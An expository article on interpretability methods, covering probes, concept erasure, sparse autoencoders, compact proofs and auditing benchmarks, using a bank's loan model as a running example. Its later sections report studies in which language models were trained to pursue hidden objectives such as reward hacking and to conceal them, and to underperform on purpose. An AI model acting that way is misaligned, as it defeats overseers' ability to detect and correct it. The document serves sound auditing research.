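Researchers can disable a component by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, or replacing it with the output from a different prompt. They can do this to the whole component or only to its connection with another, and at every token position or only some. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices. They reviewed seven earlier studies of circuits and localisation, and no two had used the same procedure. A circuit that scores high under one procedure may therefore score much lower under another, even on familiar inputs.

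Their experiments vary the test more than the inputs, but they also give a reason to expect problems when the inputs change. Replacing a component with its average deletes only the information that varies across the prompts. Anything constant across them, such as the fact that the text is in English, remains available to the circuit. On Chinese prompts, the circuit may therefore depend on components that the original test did not include in it.

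Sparse autoencoders are limited first by their training objective, which rewards good reconstruction only on the activations in the training set. Joshi and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), where probes built on sparse autoencoders failed under distribution shift. They attribute such failures to data that did not determine which internal features should generalise. For example, if positive reviews in the training data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no method can tell from those reviews alone whether an internal feature stands for sentiment or topic. Joshi and colleagues propose collecting examples where one changes without the other.

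They apply the same argument to the view that interpretability methods need only succeed on useful test tasks. A method can succeed on a test task for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, so its success supports a broader claim only if the test rules those reasons out. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. These claims often extended a result from one dataset beyond what had been tested. The count depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers don't conclude from it that the underlying findings are unreliable.

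More broadly, Joshi and colleagues propose using the theory of transportability, which describes when a causal effect measured in one population will hold in another. In principle, an engineer could use it to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will work on. They leave this to future research, so for now the theory is better for explaining why a result failed to transfer than for predicting whether a new result will transfer.

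### Data that nobody has collected

The second hospital can send some images, but there may be none from next year's scanner. Thresholded confidence and agreement between models both require images from the new source. Without them, a developer has to infer how the model would behave on unfamiliar inputs from how it behaves on familiar ones.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability methods could predict how 270 small transformers would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Each model learned to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same labels throughout the training data. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires proper nesting, meaning that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, and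 the training data contained no strings of this kind. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy did not indicate which rule they would follow on the new ones.

On familiar strings, some models had an attention head that consistently distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. These models usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues found a similar relationship in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. For "The dog that has eaten is asleep", a model can move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Has the dog that eaten is asleep?", or the main one, which gives "Is the dog that has eaten asleep?".

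These heads did not always help produce the behaviour they predicted. In the parentheses models, some heads suppressed the nesting rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In the question models, switching heads off did not change behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. Switching off a head had only weakly correlated effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' view that only variables the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. But Li and colleagues based their predictions on a pattern across hundreds of similar models, whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they could check. A hospital with one classifier cannot learn what a pattern predicts in this way, because it has no such group of models to compare.

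An engineer could still use a mechanistic account to design new tests. Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it might fail, and constructed an input to confirm it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests looking for invariances, which are changes to the input that leave the relevant internal computation the same. If a classifier's activations for pneumonia hardly change when an engineer brightens an image, images from a brighter scanner are less of a worry. If the activations change a lot, the engineer knows to test more brightened images. The paper presents this as a promising direction rather than an established method, and engineers still have to choose which changes to try.

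The parentheses models show how easily a person could overlook the relevant change. On the unfamiliar strings, a small group of them followed neither expected rule and instead called a string valid if it began with an opening parenthesis. These models all had a single layer and were trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their rule would have been right on only about 75% of the familiar strings, so they can't have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. They found the group by comparing the models' outputs on the unfamiliar strings.

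## Whether a model lacks a concept

The bank wants to assure its regulator that the loan model doesn't represent an applicant's ethnicity. The application form doesn't ask about ethnicity, but it does ask for a postcode and a first language, and the model could have learned to infer ethnicity from them. Suppose an engineer trains a probe to predict ethnicity from one layer, and the probe does no better than guessing. She could report this result as any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

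| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This probe can't read ethnicity from this layer | The same probe succeeding on new applicants | The failed probe itself |
| The model doesn't represent ethnicity | Any method that finds it, in any layer | Many different methods finding nothing, each with a known miss rate |
| The model didn't use ethnicity for this decision | An intervention on ethnicity that changes this decision | Interventions on every route from ethnicity to this output |
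| Ethnicity can never affect a decision | One applicant whose decision changes | A proof, or a design that leaves no route |

The regulator cares most about the last claim, but the probe result supports only the first. The model might also represent ethnicity without using it, like the unused copy of the credit record in an earlier example.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, points out that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its input does. The input counts as layer zero, so if postcodes predict ethnicity, every model that reads postcodes starts with some information about ethnicity. The claim that such a model lacks the concept of ethnicity is therefore more useful if it means that no layer represents ethnicity in a form that later layers could use directly.

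Attribution scores can't settle any of this, because a model can use an attribute that its attributions do not show.

### What a failed probe shows

Suppose one layer of the loan model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Applicants from group A always have equal values, (0,0) or (1,1), and applicants from group B always have unequal values, (0,1) or (1,0). All four cases are equally common. Both groups have an average of (½, ½), so a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group A. Yet the next layer needs only two ReLU units to compute

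|h₁ − h₂| = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

which is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The model could then subtract this number from each applicant's score. It would be true that the linear probe can't read ethnicity from this layer, and false that the model doesn't represent or use it.

A probe with a hidden layer would find ethnicity here. But a powerful probe can learn to compute a label that the model itself doesn't compute. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would have taught it these labels, so the probe's accuracy shows how much the probe can memorise by itself. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a large probe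 scored 96% on parts of speech and 91% on the arbitrary labels, while a linear probe scored 95% and 70%, the linear probe would give better evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

Control tasks guard against finding a concept that isn't there, and they encourage researchers to use simple probes. Someone claiming that a concept is absent risks missing one that is there, and simple probes increase that risk. The engineer should therefore also try powerful probes, on every layer and with plenty of training data, and give more weight to their failure than to a linear probe's. She also needs evidence that her probes can find a concept of this kind when it is present, which requires a test with a known answer.

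### Erasing a concept to see what changes

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a concept. They removed the concept from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the concept, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left.

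This procedure removes much more than the concept. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment on BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 of a layer's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. With so much else removed, researchers can't easily tell how much of the damage came from losing parts of speech.

The paper's own eraser, also called LEACE, is based on the theorem that a linear probe can learn nothing useful about which group an input belongs to if and only if every group has the same average activations. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. The usual training losses are convex, so the probe's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would have if it gave every member the group's average output. Since the probe is linear, that average output is its output for the group's average activations. If all the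 groups have the same average activations, the probe therefore can't do better than a constant guess.

LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations average (2, 5) in one group and (4, 5) in another group of the same size. The overall average is (3, 5), and an applicant's activations of (4.5, 6) become (3, 6). Only the first activation changes, because only its average differed between the groups.

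To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing them had only a mild effect on the model's predictions until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, whereas the older method did the most harm at layer 6. Probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the model may not depend on a concept most in the layer where it is easiest to read.

The same paper also reports erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger language models. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations.

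| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased by LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased by SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions had almost no effect, so these models depend on something that LEACE removed. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, since LLaMA 7B's error rose about 2.5 times as much with SAL as with LEACE. After LEACE, Pythia 12B also predicted text worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

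If erasing ethnicity changes nothing, however, the regulator can't conclude that the model doesn't use it. In the two-activation layer, both groups already have the same average, so LEACE finds no direction to remove and leaves every activation as it was. No decision changes, even though the model lowers the score of everyone in group B.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE is applied. It proposes an eraser that maps the members of one group exactly onto the members of the other, so that no classifier of any kind can tell them apart in this example. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can do this in general without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a network could hold the concept in effectively encrypted form.

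The guarantee is incomplete even for linear readers. Suppose an activation is always 0 in group B, while in group A it is 3 for a quarter of applicants and −1 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but if we reverse the activation's sign and use it as a score, a random member of group A outranks a random member of group B 75% of the time, an AUC-ROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative on this measure when the averages are equal.

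The guarantee also applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. *LEACE* reports an experiment in which a classifier used BERT's activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. Before erasure, the typical difference between how often it recognised women and men in the same profession was 0.198. Erasing gender reduced this to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158. Women and men had the same average activations overall, but female surgeons could still have a different average from male surgeons. Similarly, a bank that erased ethnicity in this way could still treat applicants with the same credit record differently depending on their ethnicity.

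### Gaps in a learned dictionary

The engineer could instead train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and search its dictionary for an entry representing ethnicity. If she finds none, the model may still have the concept, because the dictionary may have split it into narrower entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even though punctuation may be the category the model uses. A dictionary for the loan model could similarly have entries for particular neighbourhoods and languages but none for ethnicity.

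An entry for a general concept can also stay inactive when that concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial data in which a specific concept occurs only alongside a more general one, as "pig" occurs only with "mammal". The trained autoencoder had an entry for the general concept, but that entry was inactive whenever the specific concept was present. The specific entry's direction included the general concept's direction, so it represented both concepts.

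This happens because training favors dictionaries that use few entries at once. Suppose the directions for "mammal" and "pig" have length 1 and are at right angles. An accurate dictionary describes a pig with both entries at strength 1, for which the usual penalty is 2λ. A single entry halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. *A is for Absorption* also includes a proof that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy.

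The resulting gaps can be hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes an entry for "starts with S" that might be active on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%. Researchers can measure these gaps if they already know which words should activate the entry. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main entry misses three of ten words beginning with S and other entries cover them, so the absorption score is 30%. Someone who checked only the main entry would conclude that the concept was absent from those three words.

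A concept may also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which was about a fifth for Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries, so an entry missing from one dictionary may appear in another. An engineer can reduce these risks by training several dictionaries and running probes on the original activations, which include whatever the dictionaries leave out.

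### Whether mechanistic methods can verify an absence

Barez and colleagues think that verifying the absence of a capability is among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. Sceptics reply that proving a negative is just as hard from inside the model as from outside. A researcher who looks for circuits that produce deception and finds none still has to show that she didn't miss one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough.

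One answer to the sceptics is that engineers could run only the part of a model they understand. If an account covered 99.9% of the model and worked well by itself, they could discard the remaining 0.1% along with any deception in it. But current accounts are far less complete than that. Even in an account that seems complete, the exact strengths of the internal features could carry hidden information, since people usually summarise each feature with a short label.

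*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes any observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, as dividing inputs into classes whose members it can't tell apart. Let φ(s) be the model's representation of an input s, and let p be a probe that reads it. If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), the two representations must differ, so the probe has shown that the model distinguishes the inputs. If the readings are the same, the representations may be identical, or they may differ in a way that the probe doesn't detect. A probe can therefore show that a distinction is absent only where it preserves every difference between representations. The linear probe on the two-activation layer doesn't do this, because it gives everyone 50% even though the model has four distinct representations.

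Recording every activation would lose nothing, but it would not show whether a difference between two inputs' activations had anything to do with ethnicity. Two different inputs to a real network hardly ever produce exactly the same activations, so a complete record would nearly always show that the model distinguishes them. The theorem is about these distinctions between pairs of inputs, not about concepts, which are patterns across many inputs.

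The theorem's condition does hold in some simple cases. Suppose the loan form has a column for the applicant's title, and every weight out of this column is zero. Two forms that differ only in the title then have identical activations from the first layer onwards. This proves, without any sampling, that the title column can never affect a decision. It doesn't prove the same for gender, which the model could infer from other columns.

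Mahran also proves that behavioural tests have a similar limit. A model that makes all the distinctions a weaker model makes can, in principle, imitate it exactly, and then no behavioural test can tell the two apart. A model's failure on a test therefore shows that it lacks an ability only if we assume that it was trying to pass. Mahran notes that this is a practical concern, because van der Weij and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to imitate the capabilities of weaker ones. But the proof shows only that a suitable way of responding exists, and a real model might be unable to compute it.

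These positions conflict less than they appear to. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic methods are necessary for claims of absence, but not that they are sufficient, and they warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Mahran agrees with them about behavioural tests. The theorem rules out proving absence with a probe that loses information, but it allows a proof from the weights, as with the title column. The positions would contradict each other only if "verifying" meant proving absence with an ordinary probe or dictionary.

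A model can't perform a task that depends on a distinction it doesn't make, so proving that it lacks the distinction would also prove that it lacks the capability. But making the distinction doesn't guarantee the capability. A model could tell Welsh from Breton perfectly and still be unable to translate either, so it would be wrong to conclude that it can translate Welsh because it represents Welsh.

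Barez and colleagues still disagree with the sceptics about how much confidence an imperfect search can give. We can calculate this if we know how often the search misses concepts the model has.

### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose engineers run a chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen queries, and a detector that reads its activations never finds the chatbot using the user's ethnicity. If the detector is perfect, the engineers can be 95% confident that the chatbot uses the user's ethnicity on fewer than about 0.03% of queries, by the rule from the X-ray example (3 divided by the number of tests).

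With no detections in 10,000 queries, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 cases in 100 million queries from the same distribution. Lowering that limit to one case would require about 300 million queries without a detection. If the detector misses 40% of cases, the rate after 10,000 queries could be as high as 0.0003/0.6 = 0.05%, or 50,000 cases.

A second calculation applies to a concept that the model either has or lacks. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the concept. Let m be the miss rate and f the rate of false alarms when the concept is absent. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the concept becomes

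πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With π = 10%, f = 5% and m = 40%, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.855), or 4.5%. Reducing the miss rate to 5% gives 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855), or 0.6%.

| Probability before the search | After finding nothing, 40% miss rate | After finding nothing, 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The false-alarm rate hardly matters here, since eliminating false alarms would only lower the 4.5% to 4.3%. The miss rate and the starting probability matter a great deal, and the starting probability is often little more than a guess. If the form includes postcodes and the bank's past decisions were biased, a starting probability of 10% is probably too low for the loan model.

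Repeating the search can help if the second search finds concepts that the first missed. If two searches each miss 40% of concepts and their misses are independent, both miss only 16%, and the probability falls from 4.5% to 1.9%. But if the second search misses exactly the same concepts as the first, the probability stays at 4.5%. This fits another of Mahran's results, that an extra observer helps only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that the existing observers cannot. An engineer who has already tried a linear probe will learn little from training five more on the same data, and would do better to add a nonlinear probe, a dictionary or an intervention.

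### Proofs from a mechanistic account

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned accounts of how a model works into proofs that cover every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models answered 99.92% correctly on average.

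The models use a simple mechanism in which a single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. For the input (5, 9, 12, 40), nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the model outputs 40.

A proof can use this account to avoid checking most of the inputs. Because an attention head's output is a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on more varied ones made from the same numbers. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them. The shortest proofs rely on more of the account, such as the finding that the attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size. Where the account leaves something unexplained, the proof has to assume the worst possible value for it.

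| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Minimum accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Test only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Testing only the simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than testing every input, and still guarantees that the model answers at least 95.31% of all inputs correctly, with no sampling error. But the guarantee allows for up to 787,000 wrong answers, so it falls well short of showing that the model never fails.

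The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. Their models had one layer and no MLPs, and the problem is a serious obstacle for larger models, where errors can accumulate in many more places. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical rather than worst cases, but a regulator would then have to accept a weaker claim.

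This line of research may turn out to be more useful for checking explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for any causal account of a mechanism. An account that matches the model closely leaves less to worst-case assumptions, so it gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found this pattern in their own models when they compared proofs of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

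The bank would also have to state precisely what it wants to prove. "Changing the title column never changes the decision" is precise enough, but "the model never uses ethnicity" requires someone to define first which combinations of postcode, language and employment history count as ethnicity.

### Models that decide through named concepts

Instead of searching a finished model, the bank could build one with fewer places to look. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the input and then makes its decision from those concepts alone:

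x → c → y

For loans, the concepts might be steady income, manageable debt and reliable repayment. The designers train the first step on examples labelled with these concepts, and the second step is often a weighted sum. Ethnicity can then affect the decision only through the three concept scores.

But the scores can contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose the model gives applicants with a steady income a score of 0.80 if they belong to ethnic group A and 0.81 if they belong to ethnic group B. A person would read both scores as "steady income", but a flexible second step could use the difference to infer ethnicity. This is called leakage. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference, although the first step could still be biased. For example, it could mark income as unsteady more often in group B when the facts are the same. An auditor can test for this bias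 by comparing the scores with the applicants' real incomes.

A strict bottleneck also tends to reduce accuracy, because the named concepts rarely include everything relevant to the decision. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways around this. Hybrid models add a second, unlabelled channel z, so that y = f(c, z). One of them, CB-LLM, trains z not to contain the named concepts. This stops z from duplicating the information about income, but nothing keeps out ethnicity, which isn't a named concept. Barez and colleagues describe the same trade-off in concept embedding models, which replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers. These models recover accuracy, but the extra numbers let in information that people can't interpret.

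Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Madsen and colleagues compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The concept module sits between the network's main body and the final step that scores possible next tokens. Each token's score is the exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts of the representation. The company reports that the named concepts account for more of the prediction as its models get larger, and that the drop in performance doesn't grow with size.

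If the library includes an ethnicity concept and its contribution to a token's score is zero, that entry had no direct effect on the score. This is more than we would learn from an ordinary model. But the unnamed parts could still carry ethnicity, and the layers before the concept module could have used it to work out other concepts, such as whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Some models of this type are trained with a penalty that pushes the unnamed directions towards right angles with the named ones, but activations along directions at right angles can still carry the same information, such as a person's postcode.

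Barez and colleagues recommend concept bottlenecks when people know in advance which concepts matter. They consider concept-discovery methods more useful for safety problems nobody has anticipated, because a bottleneck can only include the concepts its designers thought of.

The bank's problem is small enough for a much simpler model, such as a scorecard that adds up points for six columns of the form and uses no other information. Anyone could then see everything that affects the decision. The bank would still need to check whether those six columns together act as a substitute for ethnicity, but it could do that by studying its applicants instead of searching a network.

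## Tests in which the right answer is known

When a search for ethnicity in the bank's loan model finds nothing, the value of that result depends mostly on the method's miss rate, which is how often it overlooks ethnicity in models that use it. An engineer can measure the miss rate only on models she already knows use ethnicity. The bank can't measure it on its own loan model, because the search is meant to find out whether that model uses ethnicity.

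Most explanations of a trained network cannot be checked against a right answer, because the network comes without a description of what it computes. Researchers can test whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, but several different circuits can pass the same test, and some methods produce plausible explanations even of random networks.

One solution is to train a known property into a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the property is, and count how often the investigator finds it. The birds on sky backgrounds were a test of this kind for attribution maps. In more recent tests, researchers have planted habits in chatbots or known circuits in small networks.

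### Building and scoring a test

Suppose the bank trains 40 new versions of its loan model. Twenty learn from decisions that engineers have altered so that applicants from one ethnic group, recognisable by postcode and first language, get lower scores. The other 20 learn from decisions made by a formula that ignores both columns. The engineers then check that the planting worked, by changing the postcode and language on some forms and confirming that only the first 20 models change their decisions. An auditor who doesn't know which models are which searches all 40 for ethnicity, with these invented results:

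| | Search finds ethnicity | Search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity planted | 12 | 8 |
| Not planted | 1 | 19 |

The miss rate is 8/20 = 40% and the false-alarm rate is 1/20 = 5%. With so few models, both figures are rough. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 19% to 64%, so a search that finds nothing could lower a 10% suspicion to anywhere between 2% and 7%.

The score also depends on what counts as finding the property. An auditor who reports that the model "relies on postcodes" is partly right, and an auditor allowed ten guesses will miss less often than one allowed a single guess. Without the 20 clean models, an auditor could get a perfect score by always answering "ethnicity".

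### An audit by human teams

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a language model in 2025. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

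This shows that such an audit can succeed, but it is a poor measure of how often audits fail. One of the four teams failed, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 81%, and all four teams studied the same model. In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose, so an audit's result can depend on what the auditors are allowed to see.

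Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, but still used the model from the original exercise.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench extends this design to many models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which researchers had observed it. Each model then received one of two kinds of further training to make it less likely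 to disclose the behaviour when asked, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

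Three of the tools need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling forces the model's reply to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and collects the results. Another tool provides transcripts from Petri, a program that probes models with set scenarios.

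| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% | 65.0–65.5% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The tools helped only on models trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had the stronger training against disclosure, agents with internal tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the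 others. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefilling were the best of the five. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

In the best case for sparse autoencoders, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had pointed the agent towards AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the assisted black-box tools. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

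A tool's miss rate can differ greatly between behaviours, which a single overall rate doesn't show. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41. Auditors of a new model don't know which behaviour to expect, so they don't know which rate applies.

The rates also depend on the agent as much as on the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. In another case, a model had been trained to cheat at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have got further with the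 same evidence.

All 56 models in the benchmark have something planted, whereas the bank includes 20 clean models, so the benchmark gives miss rates but not false-alarm rates. This matters for a tool such as honesty steering, which often made models report faults they didn't have and led the agent to investigate them. Some of the ten guesses can also be right by luck, because a stock list that includes flattery and self-promotion will sometimes match the planted behaviour. Marking each model's guesses against another model's behaviour would show how often this happens.

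### Finding known circuits

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour, whereas *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether methods can find the components responsible for a behaviour. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the right name. Its models range from GPT-2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

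For circuits, a method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. Mueller and colleagues keep the top share k of them, replace the rest with their values from an altered prompt, and calculate

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 4, then f is 0.75. Since the result depends on how many connections they keep, they repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimate

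CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. Zero is best, and random rankings score about 0.7.

The direct way to rank a connection is to patch it and measure the change in m, which takes a separate run for every connection. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects from a few runs. For an activation a with the value a′ on the altered prompt, the estimate is

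m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Like a plain saliency map, this method can give zero where the output has levelled off. The benchmark's integrated-gradients versions reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over five steps along a path of either inputs or activations.

For most tasks, nobody knows the true circuit, so CMD measures only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to use a known circuit for the name task, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. The table compares the methods on this known circuit and on three ordinary tests.

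| Method | Planted circuit (AUC-ROC, higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
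| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A learned mask is a set of on/off weights for the connections, trained to keep the model's behaviour while switching off as many connections as possible. On the larger models, learned masks needed too much memory to run, and exact patching took too long.

The estimates that need little compute did as well as or better than the more compute-intensive methods in nearly every case. This is surprising for exact patching, which the estimates approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse than it could have because its compute demands limited them to fewer examples. They add that it measures each connection separately, so its scores can be misleading about what happens when many are removed at once. The gradient methods also score connections separately, but integrated gradients may handle redundancy better, because it still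 assigns importance to both inputs of an OR gate.

The methods also ranked differently on the planted circuit. A variant of the gradient estimate that replaces activations with their averages scored 0.78, ahead of integrated gradients over inputs at 0.71. On the name task in GPT-2, the variant did worse, with a CMD of 0.29 against 0.03 for integrated gradients (lower is better). A method can therefore be good at finding circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour and less good at finding the connections the model was built to use, although one planted circuit is weak evidence for a general ranking.

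### Variables that may not be there

The benchmark's other half tests how well methods locate intermediate variables in a model, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. A method's score is the share of interventions at the location it identifies that change the answer as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from examples of the variable, did best. For the position variable in Gemma-2, a small model from Google, it averaged 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected sparse autoencoder features. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

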